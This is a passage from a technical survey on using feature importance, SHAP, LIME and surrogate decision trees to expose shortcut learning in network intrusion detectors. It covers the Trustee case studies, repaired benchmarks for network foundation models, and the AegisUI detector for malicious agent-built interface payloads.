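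For SHAP values, take a request with both signals and use the tree's attack probability as the output. The average over all requests is 0.100 and the tree gives this one 0.997. If only the status is fixed, the text is suspicious with probability 0.079, as in the whole log, and the expected output is 0.079 × 0.997 + 0.921 × 0.603 = 0.634. If only the text is fixed, it is 0.108 × 0.997 + 0.892 × 0.443 = 0.503. With two fields, the formula becomes

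φ_status = ½(0.634 − 0.100) + ½(0.997 − 0.503) = 0.514

φ_text = ½(0.503 − 0.100) + ½(0.997 − 0.634) = 0.383

Repeating this for the other three kinds of request and averaging the absolute values gives the last row of this table:

| Score | Status | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impurity importance | 0.130 | 0.014 |
| Permutation importance (accuracy) | 15.8 points | 0 |
| Drop-and-retrain importance (accuracy) | 1.1 points | 0 |
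| Mean absolute SHAP value (attack probability) | 0.113 | 0.061 |

Permutation importance reveals the shortcut most clearly here because it shows that the decisions depend only on status. SHAP gives the text a third of the credit because the text changes the probability, though never enough to move it across the threshold. Computing SHAP values for the yes-or-no decision instead would give the text zero.

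Permutation importance is just as sensitive to the choice of output. At a threshold of 40%, where the tree flags any request that has either signal, shuffling the text causes a drop of 6.7 points and shuffling status a drop of 10.2. Shuffling the text also raises log loss, which scores the probabilities themselves, from 0.090 to 0.234 bits per request, and shuffling status raises it to 0.442. An importance score therefore means little unless its author states the output and threshold it refers to.

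### When two fields carry the same information

Suppose the company's log also has an error-page flag, which is on exactly when the status is an error code. The company trains a forest of two trees and averages their probabilities. One tree splits on status and then text, and the other splits on the flag and then text. The forest classifies every logged request as the single tree did, so its classifications still depend entirely on whether an error occurred.

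Shuffling the flag alone barely shows this. When the shuffle turns off the flag on a request with an error code, the forest still classifies it as an attack if its text is suspicious, because the average of the two trees is (0.997 + 0.443) / 2 = 0.72. Without suspicious text the average is 0.30, but most attacks have suspicious text, so accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. Shuffling status alone gives the same result. If the company shuffles the two columns together, keeping each pair intact, accuracy falls by the full 15.8 points. With three copies and a detector that followed the majority of them, shuffling any one copy would not lower accuracy.

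| Score | Status | Error-page flag | Text | Status and flag together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impurity importance | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.014 | 0.130 |
| Permutation importance | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | 0 | 15.8 points |
| Drop-and-retrain importance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 points |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.113 |

Drop-and-retrain importance (LOCO) misses the shortcut completely unless the company drops both fields at once, because a model retrained without one learns to rely on the other. *MinShap* (2026) describes this substitution as a general weakness of LOCO when features are strongly dependent. SHAP divides the credit equally between the copies, so the text ranks first even though it never changed a decision.

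Fields in web logs often partly duplicate one another, though exact copies are rare. When a server sends an error page, the status code changes, and often so do the length and format of the reply. An analyst who scores such fields one at a time can wrongly conclude that none of them matters much. Scoring the fields as a group avoids this, if the analyst knows which ones belong together.

### Fields with many distinct values

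Impurity importance favours fields that take many values, even if they contain no information. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues showed this with artificial data in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). Each dataset had 120 cases, a yes-or-no label and five fields, one continuous and the others with two, four, ten and twenty categories. In the first experiment, none of the fields was related to the label, so their scores should have been similar. Over 1,000 runs, the average impurity importance was clearly higher for the continuous field and for those with many categories.

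This happens because the algorithm tries every possible split of a field and keeps the best. A field with two categories allows one split, a field with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with twenty allows more than 500,000. With so many splits to try, some split will look good by chance.

In the second experiment, the two-category field did predict the label. At the strongest setting, the label was positive in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to pick this field out, but permutation importance ranked it first in 96% of runs. When the effect was weaker, with 45% and 55% positive, permutation importance ranked it first in only 23% of runs, barely more than the 20% expected from a random choice among five fields. For the useless fields, permutation importance correctly averaged close to zero, but it varied most from run to run for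 those with many categories. Strobl and colleagues recommended a different kind of forest, which chooses its splits by a statistical test and samples without replacement. With that forest, permutation importance ranked the predictive field first in 99% of runs at the strongest setting and 37% at the weaker one.

This bias can make a detector seem more reliant on shortcuts than it is. Durations, ports and byte counts take thousands of values, while a field for suspicious text may take only two. Impurity importance can therefore rank an auxiliary field first when the detector hardly benefits from it. With a million training records, chance has less effect on splits near the top of the trees, but deep trees keep splitting until each group has only a few records, where chance matters more. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a corrected version that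 removes the bias and runs almost as fast as the original.

### Inputs that could not occur

Shuffling one of two correlated fields creates records that never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include a patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. Shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men, who are absent from its training data, so its output for them depends on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate.

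Simulations with ten features and a known formula for the outcome show the effect. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. Features 1 and 2 were correlated, and the others were independent. With a correlation of 0.9 and 2,000 records, averaged over 50 simulations, random forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above the three others of equal weight, and often above feature 9. Linear models kept the right order. Outside the data, a linear model continues in a straight line, which happens to be correct here, while the more flexible models' predictions are unreliable.

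In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Where there was data, the forest learned the right pattern and responded only to x₁. It had to guess in the empty corners, where one value was high and the other low. Some trees took their prediction there from the data nearest in x₁, and others from the data nearest in x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many records into those corners, so x₂ looks important although it has no influence on the outcome.

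When fields are correlated, permutation importance can hide a real dependence, as in the two-tree forest, where the other copy carried the signal, or exaggerate a field's weight, as in these simulations. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, add that the forest tends to choose correlated fields when it builds its trees. They propose shuffling a field only among records with similar values in the fields correlated with it. Hooker and Mentch also recommend conditional shuffling, or retraining. Both methods change what the score measures. For example, shuffling the error-page flag only among requests with the same status would leave every value unchanged, so the score would be zero.

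*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) points out that SHAP has the same difficulty, since it also mixes values from different records. Interventional SHAP draws the missing fields from background data without regard to the known ones, which produces impossible records. Conditional SHAP draws them only from records that match the known fields, which gives credit to fields the model ignores. For the single tree's yes-or-no decision on a request with both signals, interventional SHAP gives status 0.89 and text 0. Conditional SHAP gives status 0.55 and text 0.35 because 80% of the requests with suspicious text drew an error, even though changing the text would never change the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version as the default for tabular data. That seems right for finding shortcuts, because a builder wants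 to know which inputs the detector uses rather than how those inputs are correlated.

Impossible records can also make an explanation depend on behaviour that no real traffic triggers. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) wrote down rules that every valid flow record obeys, such as that a maximum can't be smaller than a mean and that a flow that does not use TCP has no TCP flags. They proved that if two detectors give the same answers on all valid records, an explanation method that tests only valid records must explain both in the same way. A method that also tests invalid records can explain the two detectors differently, even though they give the same answers on all real traffic.

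They then adapted LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the detector's outputs on random variations of the record. In 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, standard LIME returned the same top features every time it ran. With variations that followed the rules, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell to 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. The adapted version also sampled its variations differently, so excluding impossible records may not account for the whole drop. Still, the standard version's perfect repeatability was not evidence that its rankings were right.

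### Disagreement between methods and between models

These faults matter more because different explanation methods agree only weakly. On a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old and widely used intrusion dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.137 between the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP. Both methods were explaining the same model, so the difference must come from the methods themselves. On each of four datasets, the average rank correlation across all the combinations of model and method they compared was between 0.26 and 0.31.

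Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because the methods define importance differently. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes such disagreement to how a method fills in missing fields and how it treats interactions between fields. In its toy example, methods disagree even about a feature that enters the model linearly and without interactions, because that feature is correlated with another.

Even a single method can rank features differently in models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons of SHAP values between pairs of such models, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their three most important features, and in 8% they had none in common. SHAP gives the same values each time it runs on the same tree model, so random error in the method does not explain these differences.

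Retraining a model can change how its features rank by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 gradient-boosted tree models on a standard breast-cancer dataset that contains several nearly interchangeable measurements of cell size and shape. The perimeter and area of the largest cells, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. For three other pairs, the rate was 28% to 42%. Published studies had presented the order of these features as a finding. Each ranking may have been accurate for its own model, but another team with the same data could easily have got the opposite order.

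A claim that detectors for some kind of attack rely more on packet length than on duration therefore needs rankings from many trained models. A ranking from a single detector is the right evidence for a claim about that detector, subject to the faults above.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

For most detectors, nobody knows the true importance of each field, so researchers test explanation methods by planting a shortcut. They add an artificial signal to one class in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation method identifies it. Most of these tests use images.

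For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of a single class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if every signal moved fewer than 10%.

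They tested four methods for marking the pixels that most influence a prediction. On tagged images, they compared each method's map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. They scored the similarity on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range over the four methods.

| Task | Similarity when the model relies on the tag | Similarity when the model does not |
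| --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they highlighted it nearly as strongly when the model did not. For dog breeds, the simplest method scored 0.76 on the normal model and 0.71 on the one with the shortcut. An analyst could not have told the two models apart from such a map. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

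Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without any explanation, the median answer for the model with the shortcut was 4. It fell to 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, which the researchers did not count as a rejection. When they told participants in advance which spurious signals might be present, the median fell to 2 only with TCAV. This method measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept the user names beforehand, so it can only test for shortcuts the user already suspects.

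*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares the explanations a method gives for models with and without a shortcut. It argues, against the general conclusion, that some methods may be able to detect a shortcut the user doesn't know about. Bastings and colleagues planted artificial words in text and, according to Adebayo and colleagues, found that a method's success depended on the task, the type of shortcut and the dataset. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that tests of this kind cover only extreme shortcuts.

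*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained models to distinguish zebras from horses with a watermark in a growing share of the training images. When the share was 25%, the watermark already had an average importance rank of about 2.3 among 12 parts of the image, although its presence changed the model's accuracy by only 3.6%. As the share rose further, the change in accuracy reached 50% but the rank moved only to 1.5. The ranking therefore revealed the shortcut early but barely reflected how much its effect on accuracy later grew.

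*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings used to train a speech emotion recognition model. An explanation method located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92 (the probability that a true case scores higher than a false one, with chance at 0.5). A model trained on the clean recordings also gave the cough some importance, perhaps because coughs were rare in its training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, report a shortcut based on a small image patch that conventional methods failed to expose. They found it by tracing predictions to specific regions of specific training images.

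The test in *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the problem of a detector that receives both content and side information. Its classifiers took an image and a text together. One identified digits, and the answer was given away by a small corner marker in 2% of its inputs and by a line of text beginning "Site:" in another 2%. A second classified X-ray studies as normal or abnormal, and a hospital mark in 6% of them indicated "abnormal". The team kept only test cases where the model followed the planted signal against the other evidence, then checked whether the division of credit between image and text looked unusual. They also measured how well each scoring method located the marker, where 1 means perfect overlap.

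| Method | Detection AUC, digits | Detection AUC, X-rays | Overlap with marker, digits | Overlap with marker, X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
| Their own method | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by hiding parts of the input, and MM-SHAP adds up such values into one total for the image and one for the text. InterSHAP treats the image and the text as one feature each and scores their interaction separately. Hasić and colleagues' method searches for realistic edits that change the prediction, then computes importance scores from those edits. In one test, on a classifier trained to rely on the text alone, KernelSHAP identified the text as the main influence for only 40% of inputs, while MM-SHAP did so for 97%. On a classifier trained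 to rely on the image, however, MM-SHAP identified the image as the main influence for only 28%.

The high scores came from small test pools, with at most 15 cases of each kind. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a common shortcut, because it looks for predictions that differ from the model's usual behaviour. In the running example, an error code accompanies 90% of attacks, so relying on it is the detector's usual behaviour and the method could miss it.

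To study false alarms, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained ten networks on versions of a skin-cancer dataset in which between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images had a microscope-lens artefact inserted. They then audited the network trained without the artefact on test images in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. A linear probe, which tests whether a concept can be predicted from a network's internal values, gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, when the correct figure was zero. The probe was picking up the correlation in the audit data, and an auditor would have reported a shortcut that the network had not learned.

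Their own method assesses all the concepts together with the label and assigns any shared variation to the strongest of them. It assigned the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers of the clean network, and up to 43% in the output of the networks that had learned it. In simulations with a known answer, its error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives, where 0 is exact. At the final output, a standard regression measure did slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. Users have to list and label the candidate concepts, and the method can't detect one that is missing from the list.

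The detector affects how well these methods seem to work. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested maps meant to show why a detector judges an image real or synthetic. No explanation method beat a trivial control on one version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited images real, but most of the same methods beat the control on another version. The paper concludes that anyone who shows such a map to a moderator should also check that changing the marked region changes the verdict.

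Importance scores are easier to interpret for tables than for images in one respect, because table columns have names. An analyst can easily recognise "HTTP status" at the top of a list of scores, but cannot point to a blurred background at any one place on an image's importance map. False alarms are likely to carry over from images to tables, since they arise from correlations and unfamiliar inputs, which are both common in network records.

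### Dependence and legitimacy

A well-chosen importance score can show that a detector depends on a field. In the water-quality dataset *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), SHAP attributed 99.7% of a model's importance to the columns the labels came from and to altered copies of those columns. The model had only reconstructed the labelling rule, and its accuracy had not revealed this. A low score is weaker evidence that a field does not matter, because a correlated field may carry the same information.

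You can't tell from an importance score whether the dependence is legitimate, because the score is computed only from the model and the records and doesn't account for the task's purpose. In the running example, status would have the same importance, 15.8 points, whether the attacks came from a scanning tool or from real attackers. To find out which, the company has to check how it collected them.

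## What rankings and surrogate trees showed in published security detectors

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, ran checks of this kind on seven published networking models. All seven had public code and data, so the team could rebuild each model and trace a suspicious rule back to the recordings behind it. Their tool, Trustee, copies a model's decisions into a surrogate tree, a decision tree small enough for a person to read. Besides indicating which fields matter, as importance scores do, the tree shows the thresholds and how the fields combine.

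### How Trustee extracts a tree

Trustee needs only a set of records, normally the training data, and a way to query the model, so it works on any type of detector. With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues recommend as a starting point, it follows these steps:

1. Have the detector classify every training record, and use its answers as labels in place of the true ones.
2. Draw a random 30% of these records, set some of them aside, and train a decision tree on the rest.
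3. Find the set-aside records on which the tree and the detector disagree. Add them to the pool again, with the detector's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree that copies the detector best.
5. Prune this tree to the ten branches that handle the most records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, and return the tree that agrees most often with the others.

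Step 6 guards against an unlucky sample. When the team ran the procedure 50 times on one detector without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of records.

Fidelity is the measure of how well a tree copies the detector. For a detector that sorts records into classes, Trustee uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

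The F1 score here compares the tree's decisions with the detector's instead of with the usual true labels, so a faithful tree repeats the detector's mistakes.

In the running example, the company's tree flags exactly the 1,080 requests that drew an error. A surrogate with a single split on status copies it perfectly and has a fidelity of 1. A surrogate that splits on text flags 790 requests, of which the detector flags 632. Measured against the detector's flags, the text surrogate has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.59 and a fidelity of 0.68. It is almost as accurate as the detector, but it would poorly explain how the detector works.

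### What a small tree can prove

If a tree can copy a complex model using only a few fields, Jacobs and colleagues take this as a strong hint of a shortcut. They add that the task may just be easy, in which case it may not need machine learning. For example, a single threshold on packets per second may be enough to detect a flood.

Telling these cases apart takes subject expertise, and even experts may change their minds. In a January 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, the team behind Trustee, describe how an expert might suspect a rule, examine it closely, and conclude that it is sound and new to the field. A surrogate tree with no suspicious rules doesn't prove that a detector avoids shortcuts, because pruning removes the rarer branches and a tree can't imitate every model well.

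Jacobs and colleagues also suggest removing the most important field, retraining the model and extracting a new tree. If accuracy barely changes, they treat this as a strong sign of spurious correlations. That inference seems too strong, because legitimate features can also be redundant. A flood raises both the packet count and the byte count, so a detector could lose either one and remain about as accurate. But in their main cases they went further and altered the recordings or collected new attacks.

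### A VPN detector and its file headers

In 2017, another team published a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from ordinary traffic with precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Its input was 784 raw bytes from each session. Trustee produced a decision tree that matched all of the network's decisions on the test data using only three of those bytes, numbers 43, 47 and 49.

The cause was a difference in file format. Every recording of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. As a result, bytes from position 40 onwards held different information in the two classes. Byte 49 was the IP protocol number in most VPN samples (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP), but in ordinary samples it was part of the sender's hardware address and usually larger than 17. The tree's top rule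 tested whether byte 49 was at most 17, and the other two bytes handled exceptions, such as two machines with unusually small numbers in that part of their address.

The team tested this explanation by overwriting parts of the VPN samples and running the network again. The scores below are averages over the two classes.

| Bytes altered | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
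| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.889 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Scrambling the first 128 bytes brought average recall close to 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Those bytes probably include some of the first packet's contents, because the headers of a typical VPN sample end at around byte 68. But scrambling only the first 64 bytes, which are nearly all header, cut recall by 20 points.

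Altering the three bytes used by the tree did not change the network's decisions, although according to the tree it should have made the network misclassify every VPN sample. The missing header shifted everything after it, so many other bytes also indicated the class. Similarly, a surrogate that splits on status alone would copy every decision of the two-tree forest in the previous section, yet shuffling status hardly changed the forest's accuracy. A surrogate tree with perfect fidelity shows that a few fields are enough to reproduce the detector's decisions on the recorded data, but not that the detector uses those fields.

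### A Heartbleed detector and an open connection

Heartbleed is a flaw in encryption software that lets an attacker read parts of a server's memory. The attacker sends a short "heartbeat" message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server replies with a message of the stated length, filling the extra space with whatever is in its memory.

The Heartbleed attack appears in CIC-IDS-2017, a dataset of attacks and background traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity generated artificially. Many intrusion-detection studies use it. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on its 78 ready-made flow features and got the same near-perfect scores as earlier studies. The dataset has very few Heartbleed flows, and only three were in the quarter held out for testing.

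The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes, so the team pruned it to three branches. The top rule identified every Heartbleed attack by checking whether the largest packet in the server's replies exceeded about 12,000 bytes. When the team removed this field, the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. The packet recordings showed that both values were high because the attack tool had never closed its connection between heartbeat messages.

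The team then generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool, but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest identified none of them as Heartbleed.

Response size is reasonable evidence of the attack, which works by making the server send more than it should. The long connection only reflected how the person or script ran the tool. The new attacks kept similar response sizes, so the forest should have recognised them if it followed the surrogate's top rule. Its votes must also have depended on timing or on other fields that change when a connection closes. An analyst who had read only the pruned tree might have approved the detector, because the tree's one rule for Heartbleed made sense.

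### A bit-level detector and the distance to the attacker

The nPrint system takes the individual bits of packet headers as input, so nobody has to choose or compute features. Each header bit in the first five packets becomes a field with the value 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet lacks that bit, for a total of 4,480 fields. nPrintML, a detector built this way, scored an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017, and Jacobs and colleagues extracted a surrogate tree from it with a fidelity of 0.999.

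The tree separated harmless traffic from attacks mainly by bits of the time-to-live field (TTL). The sender's operating system sets this counter and each router along the way lowers it by one, so its value on arrival depends on the operating system and the number of routers in between. In CIC-IDS-2017, the harmless traffic came from machines inside the recorded network and the attacks from machines outside it. Most attacks came from a computer running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64. The denial-of-service flood came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128, so two bits were enough to identify it.

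Removing the TTL field did not solve the problem. The team kept deleting the most prominent fields and retraining until only the TCP options, the part of the header for optional connection settings, were left. The detector still scored 0.990, and its surrogate trees still split the classes on single bits. Thousands of bits from one small set of machines gave the detector many accidental ways to tell the classes apart.

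To test on real traffic, the team recorded about 12 hours of it at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and labelled it using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based intrusion detector.

| Class | Flows in the test | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless (no alert) | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0 | 0 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 |

The network, the attackers' tools and the method of labelling all differed from those of the training data, so the table can't show how much of the failure was due to TTL. However, the team found that the detector failed on port scans because it recognised a scan by the absence of a second packet. Most scans in its training data consisted of a single packet, but most of those on the campus network had a second one, which scanners send to cancel the connection before the target's flood protection reacts.

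### Kitsune and the rate of packets

Kitsune, another of the seven models, is a less clear-cut case. It learns what normal traffic looks like and gives a high anomaly score to anything that departs from it. Its developers had tested it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, searches for more victims and takes part in flooding attacks. A surrogate tree with three branches explained 94% of the variation in Kitsune's scores using only the number of recent packets from a device, counted over windows of about a second and about a minute.

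Packet rate is legitimate evidence here, but the recorded attack had an exceptionally high rate, about six times that of normal traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the infected devices' requests out over time, Kitsune's scores fell to the level of harmless traffic. Some harmless packets also got extreme scores in the altered recordings, probably because the changes disturbed Kitsune's running averages. The team concluded that Kitsune could not reliably detect a lower-rate Mirai attack, and left open how well it might detect other attacks after training on more representative data.

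### The later models

By January 2025, Willinger and colleagues had examined nine models from eight papers published between 2017 and 2023. They considered a model credible if it worked in new settings and its users understood how it made decisions, and they judged none of the nine credible. In every case, they traced the fault to how the training data had been collected, generated, represented or used.

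The nine-out-of-nine result can't be generalized to the whole field, because the team searched informally for papers that they could reproduce and that reported F1 scores close to 1. Datasets with easy shortcuts are probably overrepresented in such papers. Jacobs and colleagues had also warned that their own cases were in no way representative.

The newest models are network foundation models, which learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled traffic before training on a specific task. In a later version of *netFound*, Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023) reproduced three of them and compared them with their own model. They repaired two datasets. In Crossmarket, a collection of mobile-app traffic, they removed the TCP options, which contained a timestamp unique to each app. In the Heartbleed recordings, they split the long connection into separate flows between attacks. Crossmarket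 scores are the percentage of cases where the right app was among the model's ten best guesses, and Heartbleed scores are F1, also given as a percentage.

| Model | Crossmarket, original | Crossmarket, repaired | Heartbleed, original | Heartbleed, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ET-BERT | 99.8 | 32.8 | 99.99 | 0 |
| YaTC | 99.7 | 63.5 | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 97.2 | 87.0 | 99.99 | 0 |
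| netFound (large) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 99.98 | 99.98 |

Pretraining on large amounts of traffic did not stop the three older models from relying on the same Heartbleed shortcut as the random forest. Pcap-Encoder's developers had designed their tests to avoid several known shortcuts, which may explain why its performance dropped much less than the others' on Crossmarket. It still failed just as completely on Heartbleed.

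netFound doesn't receive the TCP options, so removing them didn't affect it. On the original Crossmarket data it looked by far the worst of the four models, with 65.4%, because it could not use the timestamp. A researcher who chose a model by the standard test would have rejected it. Beltiukov and colleagues had a stake in this comparison, and Pcap-Encoder still did better than netFound on Crossmarket even with the TCP options removed.

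### Rankings read as knowledge about attacks

Other studies have ranked the fields of similar detectors and interpreted the results as facts about how attackers behave. Hossan, Rubel and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention*, trained several models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Their best model, a neural network, was 99.1% accurate. They report that three fields carry about 70% of the total importance, and they give a reason for each:

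| Field | Importance | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow duration | 0.28 | Floods produce very short flows, and intruders may keep connections open unusually long |
| Packet length | 0.24 | Some floods use packets of the maximum size, and scans often use small ones |
| Destination port | 0.18 | Attackers aim at the ports of particular services, such as port 22 for remote login |

The 70% is probably a share of only the six fields with published scores. With protocol type (0.12) and the packet counts in each direction (0.10 and 0.08) included, those scores add up to exactly 1.00, but the dataset has about 80 features and the models also used others, such as the gaps between packets. The scores are also impurity importances, so the bias described earlier may have inflated those of duration and packet length. They come from a random forest, and the neural network may rank the fields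 differently.

The reasons are plausible, but they don't establish that the detector uses the fields that way. Intruders may well keep connections open, but in CIC-IDS-2017 a long connection was a side effect of how someone ran the Heartbleed tool. A port identifies a service, so an administrator logging in to port 22 uses the same port as an attacker guessing passwords. In the surrogate tree for CIC-IDS-2017, thresholds around ports 21 and 22 were enough to identify the two password-guessing attacks. Jacobs and colleagues called this a likely shortcut. It works only as long as harmless users rarely connect to those ports.

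Hossan and colleagues report a perfect AUC of 1.00 but warn that it can reflect an unusually easy dataset, leakage or their rebalancing of the classes. They randomly split one dataset into training and test records, and they call for a test on outside data.

Even a feature that reflects how attackers behave may be easy for them to change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lists 42 of the 82 features in a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017 as controllable by an attacker, including flow duration and most measures of packet length. A detector that relies on these features could classify today's attacks correctly and still be easy to evade.

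### Two readings of the initial window size

The interpretation of another field, the TCP window, is disputed. When two machines set up a TCP connection, each announces a window, the number of bytes it will accept before it has to confirm receipt. The starting value depends largely on the operating system and its settings.

Mutalib, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable Recursive Feature Elimination to detect Advanced Persistent Threats*, trained a random forest on CIC-IDS-2017 and reduced its 80 features to 20. The server's and client's initial window sizes had the two highest importance scores, and they were in the top three by SHAP value, along with flow duration. Smaller windows shifted the forest's predictions towards "attack". Mutalib and colleagues conclude that the two fields are crucial for distinguishing malicious traffic, and recommend rankings like theirs as a guide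 for analysts.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), by contrast, judged a detector's reliance on the server's initial window to be a shortcut created by how its own testbed produced traffic. It reasoned that an overloaded server might announce a smaller window, but that the link to an attack should be weak. The finding concerns a different dataset, so it does not prove that the same field is spurious in CIC-IDS-2017.

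Several facts make a shortcut more likely there too. Most attacks in CIC-IDS-2017 came from one Kali Linux machine, so any setting typical of that machine can serve as a label for "attack", as its TTL did. Mutalib and colleagues don't explain how an attack would change the window. Their accuracy of 99.97%, with recall of 87%, adds little support, because only 857 of the 504,473 test flows were attacks and a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 99.83%. They also argue that the model is robust to new attacks because it did well on types such as Heartbleed, but those flows came from the same recordings. A forest that Jacobs and colleagues trained on this dataset failed on every new Heartbleed attack.

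A plausible story about how attackers use a field would not be conclusive, because researchers can find one for almost any field. *XAI-based Feature Selection for Improved Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) proposes one for a related setting, the window scale, in which an attacker could enlarge the window to attack the network and control the movement of data. However, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* does not list initial window sizes among the features that attackers control.

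An experiment could decide between the two readings by separating the attack from the machine that carries it out. The two readings predict different results for a detector that relies on the window:

| Test traffic | If the window reflects the attack | If the window identifies the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attack from the original attack machine | Flagged | Flagged |
| Same attack from a machine that had sent harmless traffic | Flagged | Missed |
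| Harmless browsing from the original attack machine | Not flagged | False alarm |

This design suits the client's window. For the server's window, the researchers would have to attack several servers with different settings and also send harmless traffic to each one. If overload is the real cause, the window should also shrink as the attack gets faster. The existing recordings contain only attack traffic and harmless traffic from other machines, so a held-out test on them can't distinguish the two readings.

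The equivalent test for flow duration is to run the same attack at different speeds and vary how it closes connections. Jacobs and colleagues did this for Heartbleed, and the detector failed. Hossan and colleagues' detector has not been tested this way.

### Structure and meaning in AegisUI

Network flows contain little readable content, so these cases can't show whether a detector relies more on easy measurements than on meaningful ones when it receives both. *AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) studied a detector that does receive both. Some AI agents now build the screen a user sees by sending a payload, a structured description of the screen's buttons, forms and data sources. A payload can meet every formal rule and still be malicious, for example if a button labelled "View invoice" deletes the user's account.

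Uddin and Hajira generated 3,000 harmless payloads and made 1,000 malicious ones by altering harmless ones:

| Attack | Payloads | Change | Adds components? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workflow anomaly | 258 | Puts approvals before the required checks | No |
| Phishing | 232 | Adds fields that ask for passwords or card numbers | Yes |
| Data leakage | 228 | Connects a display to confidential data | No |
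| Manipulative interface | 207 | Gives a destructive button a harmless label | No |
| Layout abuse | 75 | Adds 6 to 12 nested layers and 15 to 40 filler components | Yes |

They summarised each payload in 18 numbers. Eight describe structure, including the number of components, the depth of nesting and the size in bytes. Five are semantic, including a count of sensitive words and a score for mismatches between a button's label and its action. Three describe the connections to data sources (bindings), and two describe timing. A random forest trained on all 18 had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.74.

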